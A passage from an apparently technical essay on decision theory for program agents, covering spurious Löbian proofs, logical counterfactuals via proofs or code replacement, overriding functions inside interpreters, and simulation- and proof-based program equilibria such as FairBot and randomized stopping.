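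Suppose PA proves that the agent takes the $5. Then PA proves that the agent doesn't take the $10, and so it proves "if the agent takes the $10, it gets 0". The agent finds this proof first, compares 5 with 0 and takes the $5. This reasoning can be carried out in PA, so PA proves "if PA proves that the agent takes the $5, then the agent takes the $5".

By Löb's theorem, whenever PA proves "if PA proves S, then S", it also proves S. So PA proves that the agent takes the $5, and the agent does. The proof that taking the $10 pays nothing is valid but spurious, meaning that it depends on the agent not taking the $10 and not on how much the agent would get by taking it.

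Spurious proofs can also come from outside the agent. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012), an agent accepts any valid proof that an action is best, and a malicious program uses Löb's theorem to supply one for taking the $5. An agent could also find a spurious proof by accident. If the world program does a long calculation before paying the $10, the natural proof gets longer, but the spurious one can skip the calculation. An agent that looks at short proofs first might then find the spurious one before the natural one.

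### Taking any action proved impossible

Vladimir Nesov proposed a safeguard in which the agent, before looking at any payoffs, checks whether its theory proves that it won't take some action, and if so, takes that action immediately. Participants in these discussions call this "playing chicken with the universe." With this rule in place, a theory that proves only true statements can't prove that the agent won't take a given action, because the agent would then take it and make the theorem false. The rule therefore never takes effect.

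*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* applies the rule to Newcomb's problem. The theory proves from the world program alone that one-boxing pays $1,000,000. If the theory also proved that one-boxing pays $42, it would prove that the agent doesn't one-box. The rule would then make the agent one-box, so the theory would have proved something false. A sound theory therefore proves only one payoff for each action, and the order in which the agent looks for payoffs no longer matters.

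Trying the best outcome first has the same effect without a separate rule. Benson-Tilsen proves that, for the agents in that paper, this is the only search order that guarantees the best available payoff whatever payoffs the actions have. But Benson-Tilsen isn't fully satisfied with the rule, which has the agent deliberately sabotage its self-knowledge. It isn't clear that an agent able to edit its own code would keep the rule.

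The rule also doesn't remove every misleading implication. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives an example along these lines:

```
def U():
    if A() == 1:
        return 10 if PA is consistent else 0
    return 5

def A():
    if PA proves "if A() = 1, then U() = 10":
        return 1
    return 2
```

Since PA is consistent, returning 1 should make `U()` return 10. But if `A()` returned 1, PA would have proved the sentence in quotation marks. PA would also prove that `A()` returns 1, and hence that `U()` returns 10 and that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, PA would then be inconsistent, and `U()` would return 0. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves "if A() = 1, then U() = 0". The agent returns 2 and gets 5.

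Here PA can't prove that `A()` doesn't return 1, since that would also amount to proving its own consistency, so the rule would make no difference. The implication is true and provable, but it describes a world in which PA is inconsistent, and so doesn't tell us what we want to know about the payoff from returning 1.

### Is a proof the same as a replacement?

In the discussion of *Decisions with Non-Logical Counterfactuals*, reavowed hoped to avoid such trouble by replacing code, because then nobody has to suppose that a program returns something it doesn't. A commenter answered that the two methods face the same problem, since these statements are equivalent:

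- "A() = 1" provably implies "B() = 2".
- Some program C is provably equivalent to B and returns 2 once we replace every exact copy of A inside C with 1.

We can test this claim in both directions, assuming that A and B both halt. If the first statement is true, we write this program:

```
def C():
    if A() == 1:
        return 2
    return B()
```

C is provably equivalent to B, because both return 2 if `A()` is 1, and otherwise C returns whatever B does. When we replace A with 1, C returns 2, as the second statement requires.

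Now suppose that the second statement is true. If `A()` is 1, replacing A with 1 doesn't change what C returns, so C already returned 2, and so did B. The theory can prove each of these steps, so the first statement follows. This direction requires that C use only the value A returns. If C counted the characters in A's code, for instance, the replacement could change the result even when `A()` is 1.

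The claim is correct under these conditions. But the program in the first direction shows how weak the second statement is, because we copied the 2 into C from the theorem. The definition doesn't require C to use A the way B does.

### Adding a multiple of zero

reavowed objected that allowing any equivalent program is too permissive. Suppose that `A()` is 0 and `B()` is 5. Let B′ be B with every exact copy of A replaced by some other program that returns 0, and let C return

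B′() + k × A()

for a number k of our choice. C returns 5 + k × 0 = 5, so it is provably equivalent to B. The only copy of A in it is the one we added. When we replace that copy with 1, C returns 5 + k. With k = −3 the answer is 2, and with k = 95 it is 100. This works even if B is just the line `return 5` and has nothing to do with A.

The objection doesn't refute the claimed equivalence. If A is an ordinary program that halts, PA can prove that `A()` is 0 by tracing its run step by step. It can then prove both "if A() = 1, then B() = 2" and "if A() = 1, then B() = 100". So the replacement method gives every answer in exactly the case where the proof method does, as the commenter's claim implies.

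The trick also fails when proofs work properly. If the theory can't determine whether `A()` is 0 or 1, as with an agent that takes any action proved impossible, it can't prove that k × A() is 0. C is then not provably equivalent to B, so we can't use it.

### Replacing only what is already there

reavowed suggested a repair. Instead of starting from any program equivalent to B, we start from B itself, and replace only subprograms that are provably equivalent to A. If B contains none, the result is B, so `return 5` stays at 5 and nobody can add a term from outside.

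This blocks the counterexample, but the answer now depends on how someone wrote B. Each of these versions returns 5 when `A()` is 0:

| Code of B | Result if PA can prove that `A()` is 0 | Result if the theory can't tell whether `A()` is 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| `5` | 5 | 5 |
| `5 + A()` | 6 | 6 |
| `5 + 3*A()` | 8 or 6 | 8 |
| `5 + 7*0` | 12 or 6 | 5 |

In the third row, both `A()` and `3*A()` return 0, so both are provably equivalent to A. Replacing the first gives 5 + 3 = 8, and replacing the second gives 5 + 1 = 6. A rule to replace *all* the equivalent subprograms doesn't help, because one contains the other. In the last row, the programmer has written a multiple of zero into B, and the earlier trick works again.

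The last column looks much better. If the theory doesn't determine what `A()` returns, we can't use it to prove that `3*A()` or a plain 0 equals `A()`, so only the call to `A()` itself qualifies. But in that case the proof method gives the same answers without replacing anything.

The two methods still differ when B depends on A without containing it. Suppose A starts at 0 and adds 1 if a search succeeds, and B returns `5 + 3*A()`. A compiler could turn B into code that starts at 5 and adds 3 if the search succeeds. No part of this code returns the value of `A()`, so the repaired method leaves B unchanged and gives 5. The theory can still prove "if A() = 1, then B() = 8", because A() = 1 implies that the search succeeded.

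The repair also requires finding the equivalent subprograms, which by Rice's theorem no procedure can do in every case. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* gives no abstract definition of when two algorithms are the same. A commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* considered a similar repair, replacing the agent with an equivalent program that is opaque to the theory, and noted that anyone who could find all the instances to replace would already have solved the problem.

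## Overriding a function inside a program that simulates it

An instance is easy to find when the code calls the function by name. It is much harder to override a function when another program stores its source code as data and works out the result from that. Here, `interpret` is a function that carries out the instructions in any text we give it:

```
source = "return 3 * 3"

def f():
    return 3 * 3

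def g():
    return f() == interpret(source)
```

`g()` computes a value twice, once by calling `f` and once through `interpret`, and compares the results, as duplicate checks do to detect faults. Normally both results are 9 and `g()` returns true. If we override `f` so that every call returns 10, `g()` returns false, because `interpret` never calls `f` and still gets 9 by reading the text and multiplying 3 by 3.

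The call `f()` also relies on an interpreter, Python. The override changes what Python finds when it looks up the name `f`, but `interpret` doesn't look up that name. If the text were `return f()` and `interpret` looked up names in the surrounding program, it would get 10 too.

### Where to write the 10

| Change | `f()` | `interpret(source)` | `g()` | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 9 | true | nothing |
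| Override calls to `f` | 10 | 9 | false | the two runs disagree |
| Also override the interpreter's answer for this text | 10 | 10 | true | the interpreter's steps lead to 9 |
| Replace the code of `f` and the stored text | 10 | 10 | true | nothing, but `f` is a different program |

Suppose `interpret` keeps a record of its steps. If we override only its final answer, the record shows that 3 × 3 is 9 and that the answer is 10. We could instead change the multiplication step so that 10 follows from it, but then the record contains 3 × 3 = 10. As with `3 + 3 + 3` in the first section, at least one step has to be wrong. A wrong step does no harm if nothing else in the program reads the record.

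Replacing the source code avoids the contradiction, because `return 10` does return 10. This is the idea behind Taylor's policy-dependent source code. However, the replacement has its own effects if something else in the program reads the text. A routine that counts characters gets 12 for `return 3 * 3` and 9 for `return 10`. Using `return 3 + 7` would keep the count at 12, but a routine that looks for an asterisk would still give a different result. The supposition that `f` returned 10 doesn't determine which text to use.

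### Interpreters inside interpreters

The text we give to an interpreter can itself be the code of an interpreter. Suppose an outer interpreter runs the code of an inner one, which runs the code of `f`. There are now three places to write the 10:

| Where we write 10 | Value `f` returns | Inner interpreter's answer | Outer interpreter's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Outer answer | 9 | 9 | 10 |
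| Inner answer | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Value `f` returns | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The deeper we make the change, the more of the system is consistent with it. But even in the last row, the innermost record still contains 3 × 3 = 9.

The right place to intervene is also harder to find at deeper levels. To the outer interpreter, the inner one's 9 is part of a large block of data, and it may be only partly written. *Climbing Up the Semantic Tower* (Rideau, 2026) describes a way to change how a computation is implemented while it runs, using "safe points" where the computation can be observed at a higher level than the one it runs at. An override of `f` inside an interpreter needs a similar point, where the data in memory corresponds to a definite state of `f`.

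Some languages let a program access the interpreter that runs it. *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) describes 3-LISP, in which each interpreter runs on another copy of itself, and a program can insert code one level below its own. Such a program could find an override at that level and remove it.

The tower of interpreters may have infinitely many levels. In an example from *SEA* (2017), a variable `x` contains the instruction to run the text in `x`. Each run starts another, so none finishes. If we made the fifth run return 10, the four runs waiting for it could also return 10. An override can therefore make a program return an answer when it would otherwise run forever.

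### Predicting without running the code

A predictor might not run `f`. Suppose it reads `return 3 * 3`, applies the rule that an odd number times an odd number is odd, and prints "odd". It never computes the 9, so there is no 9 to replace. If we override `f` to return 10, the prediction is wrong, and to correct it we would have to know that "odd" described the return value of `f`, but if we override `f` to return 11, the prediction is still right.

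A predictor that searches for proofs has the same problem. It can prove from the source code that `f` returns 9. If we change the 9 in the last line of the proof to 10, the proof is no longer valid. If we change the rules of arithmetic so that 10 follows, the predictor can prove anything. For it to have a valid proof that `f` returns 10, we have to replace the source code.

Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor of human choices would have to simulate people's thoughts. That may be true of people, but a short proof is enough to predict some programs perfectly without simulating them. So even if simulating an agent creates another instance of it, predicting it perfectly doesn't have to.

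### Two programs that simulate each other

Let `ann` and `bob` be programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma and can read each other's source code. As before, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player 0. Each program simulates the other and copies its move, so `ann` simulates `bob`, which simulates `ann`, and so on. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) point out in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that this natural strategy never produces an answer against itself.

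If we override only `ann`'s own move with "cooperate", `ann` halts but `bob` doesn't, because `bob` is still interpreting `ann`'s original code. If we override every run of `ann`, including the simulated ones, both programs halt and make the move we chose, whether "cooperate" or "defect". The original programs are consistent with both cooperating or both defecting but never reach either outcome, much like the equations x := y and y := x.

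Now suppose that `bob` does the opposite of what it finds, while `ann` still copies. If we override a single simulated run of `ann` with "cooperate", what the real `ann` does depends on the depth of that run. At the first level down, `bob` sees `ann` cooperate and defects, so the real `ann` defects. At the second level, `bob` reverses the choice twice, so the real `ann` cooperates. "Suppose `ann` cooperated" therefore has no definite result until we specify which runs it covers.

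### Breaking the regress

The simplest remedy is a time limit. Suppose each program simulates the other for at most a million steps and defects if it has no answer by then. Two such programs always defect, because the simulated program also has a limit of a million steps and the outer one runs out of time first. If they instead cooperate when time runs out, they cooperate with each other, but an opponent can exploit them by wasting a million steps and then defecting.

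In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Filan describes a tournament that disqualified programs for running too long. Many entrants avoided simulation and searched the opponent's code for a phrase indicating that it would cooperate. Oesterheld recalls that the winner of an earlier tournament contained such words but defected anyway.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a better solution, which is to stop at random. The program cooperates immediately with a small probability, and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies its move. If that probability is 10%, a chain of simulations between two such programs contains ten runs on average and is certain to end. The last run always cooperates, and each earlier run in the chain copies that move.

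A program that always defects against this one gets 3 with probability 0.1 and 1 with probability 0.9, for an average of 1.2. Cooperating would have given it 2. Lowering the probability of stopping to 1% reduces the defector's average to 1.02 but makes the chain ten times as long.

If `ann` and `bob` both use this strategy with a 10% chance of stopping, the effect of an override again depends on which runs we change:

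| What we override | `ann`'s average payoff for cooperating | `ann`'s average payoff for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Only `ann`'s own move | 2 | 3 |
| Every run of `ann`, including those `bob` simulates | 2 | 1.2 |

A small difference in the code can determine which row we get. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* gives a Python version in which the program passes itself to the opponent as something to call instead of text to interpret, so overriding the function also applies in the simulated runs.

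Random stopping can fail with three players. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that if each program simulates both of the others, the simulations multiply. With a 10% chance of stopping, each run starts 1.8 new runs on average. If a single random draw determines whether a program simulates both opponents or neither, the whole calculation ends with probability 1/9.

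Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. Suppose the list begins 0.7, 0.4, 0.05, and a program answers without simulating anyone if the first number is below 0.1. The real programs get the whole list. They simulate every player with the 0.7 removed, and again with both the 0.7 and the 0.4 removed. The second list starts with 0.05, so every program given it answers immediately. Since each simulation gets a shorter list than the program that started it, the process has to end. Removing numbers from the list is an ordinary intervention on the programs' inputs, and it doesn't change their code or how they compute from those inputs.

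Barasz and colleagues use proof instead of simulation. Their FairBot cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. When two FairBots meet, Peano arithmetic can prove from their code that if there is a proof that they both cooperate, then they both cooperate. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove that they both cooperate, and so they do.

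Mutual defection would have been equally consistent. In the interview, Oesterheld explains that two programs that looked for a proof of defection, and defected if they found one, would defect against each other by the same argument. The equations alone allow both outcomes, and the code determines which one occurs. But if we override only one FairBot's move with "defect", the other still finds its proof about the original code and cooperates.

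### Programs that do the opposite

An override can give well-defined results even when another program does the opposite of `f`. Suppose an opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma computes the agent's move and makes the other one. If we override every run of the agent, the agent gets 0 for cooperating and 3 for defecting.

The difficulty arises when the agent also tries to match the opponent, which gives the loop x := 1 − y and y := x. This loop has no solution. If we override the agent with "cooperate", the opponent defects, so the agent's code would have returned "defect". If we override it with "defect", its code would have returned "cooperate". No override agrees with the agent's code, so we can't choose one that does, as we could when two programs copied each other.

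Randomness can make such a loop consistent. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, use a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to give a certain output, even if that program consults the oracle itself. One of their examples is a program that asks whether it is more likely than not to output α, and then does whichever the oracle says is less likely:

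- If the oracle always says yes, the program never outputs α, so the oracle is wrong.
- If the oracle always says no, the program always outputs α, so the oracle is wrong again.
- If the oracle says yes half the time, the program outputs α with probability exactly 1/2. The oracle may answer at random in this case, so there is no contradiction.

Players who consult the same reflective oracle can predict each other without an endless chain of simulations. No ordinary program can reproduce the oracle exactly, but Wyeth and colleagues show that a program can approximate it with guesses that eventually become as accurate as we like. We never know how accurate the guesses are at a given time.

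*Problematic Problems for TDT* turns the same idea into a decision problem. TDT, or timeless decision theory, is an earlier theory of Yudkowsky's. A predictor simulates a TDT agent choosing one of ten boxes, then puts $1 million in the box that the agent is least likely to choose. If several boxes are tied, it uses the one with the lowest number. A TDT agent that always chooses the same box gets nothing. Its best strategy is to choose each box with 10% probability. The predictor then puts the money in box 1, and the agent has a 10% chance of finding it. An agent with a different theory can work this out and take box 1.

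### The anti-Newcomb problem

In the anti-Newcomb problem, the predictor simulates a UDT agent instead of the player, and puts $1 million in the opaque box if the simulated agent takes only that box. The transparent box contains $1,000.

| Player | Simulated UDT agent | Player's choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDT agent | takes one box | one box | $1,000,000 |
| Causal decision theorist | takes one box | both boxes | $1,001,000 |

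The UDT agent treats the simulation as an instance of itself. If it overrides its choice with "both boxes" everywhere, the opaque box is empty and it gets only $1,000, so it takes one box. The causal decision theorist isn't in the simulation and can take both boxes safely.

*Problematic Problems for TDT* describes the same problem with a TDT agent in the simulation. It contrasts this with a predictor that leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who uses TDT, which is obviously unfair. The anti-Newcomb problem is fair in the sense that any two players who make the same choice get the same payoff, whatever their reasons. But a commenter replied that the players don't face quite the same problem, because everyone except the TDT agent can be sure they aren't in the simulation.

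Another commenter suggested a version that treats the theories equally. A coin toss determines whether the predictor simulates a TDT agent or a causal one. The TDT agent takes one box and gets $1 million half the time, for an average of $500,000. The causal agent takes both boxes and gets either $1,001,000 or $1,000, for an average of $501,000. The causal agent does better only because TDT agents take one box, since if they took both, everyone would get $1,000.

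The outcome also depends on what counts as an instance. Suppose two TDT programs are identical except for a comment in the source code, which the interpreter ignores, and the predictor simulates the program without the comment. One participant argued that the program with the comment can take both boxes, because it detects that the simulated code differs from its own, while the simulated program detects an exact copy of itself. Even if the two programs use the same function, they give it different inputs.

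The same participant argued that these programs should still cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each sees an opponent that differs from it only by a comment, so their inputs match. Comparing inputs as well as code is more careful than comparing code alone, but an agent must then decide which differences between inputs matter. It also doesn't help the program that the predictor simulates, which still gets $1,000 less than its near-copy.

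### Difficulties for every theory

We can build a similar problem for any decision theory. The world program simulates an agent with that theory facing the same problem, then pays the player slightly more for choosing differently from the simulated agent. An agent that follows the theory and always makes the same choice gets the lower payoff, while a simple program written to make the other choice gets the higher one. So we can't reject overrides just because some other agent does better in the anti-Newcomb problem. In the interview, Oesterheld says that most people would require a fair problem to depend on what agents do and not on which theory they use, but thinks this requirement isn't sufficient.

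The endless regress doesn't depend on overrides either. Wyeth and colleagues' players only look for the best reply to each other's strategies, yet they would simulate each other forever without something like the oracle. Neal finds that causal decision theory's recommendation can also become unstable when a predictor simulates the agent in a variant of Newcomb's problem with a sequence of decisions, although there are reasonable ways to resolve this. Neal also finds that if a predictor runs several unreliable simulations, the best choice may be to decide at random.

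The problem of choosing where to write the 10 is specific to overrides. An agent that changes only its own action can accept that `g()` would return false, without altering an interpreter's answer, a proof or a stored copy of its code. But it then considers a case in which an accurate simulation of the agent gives the wrong answer. An agent that overrides its function everywhere avoids this mismatch, but only if it can identify which runs, texts and conclusions have to change with the function.
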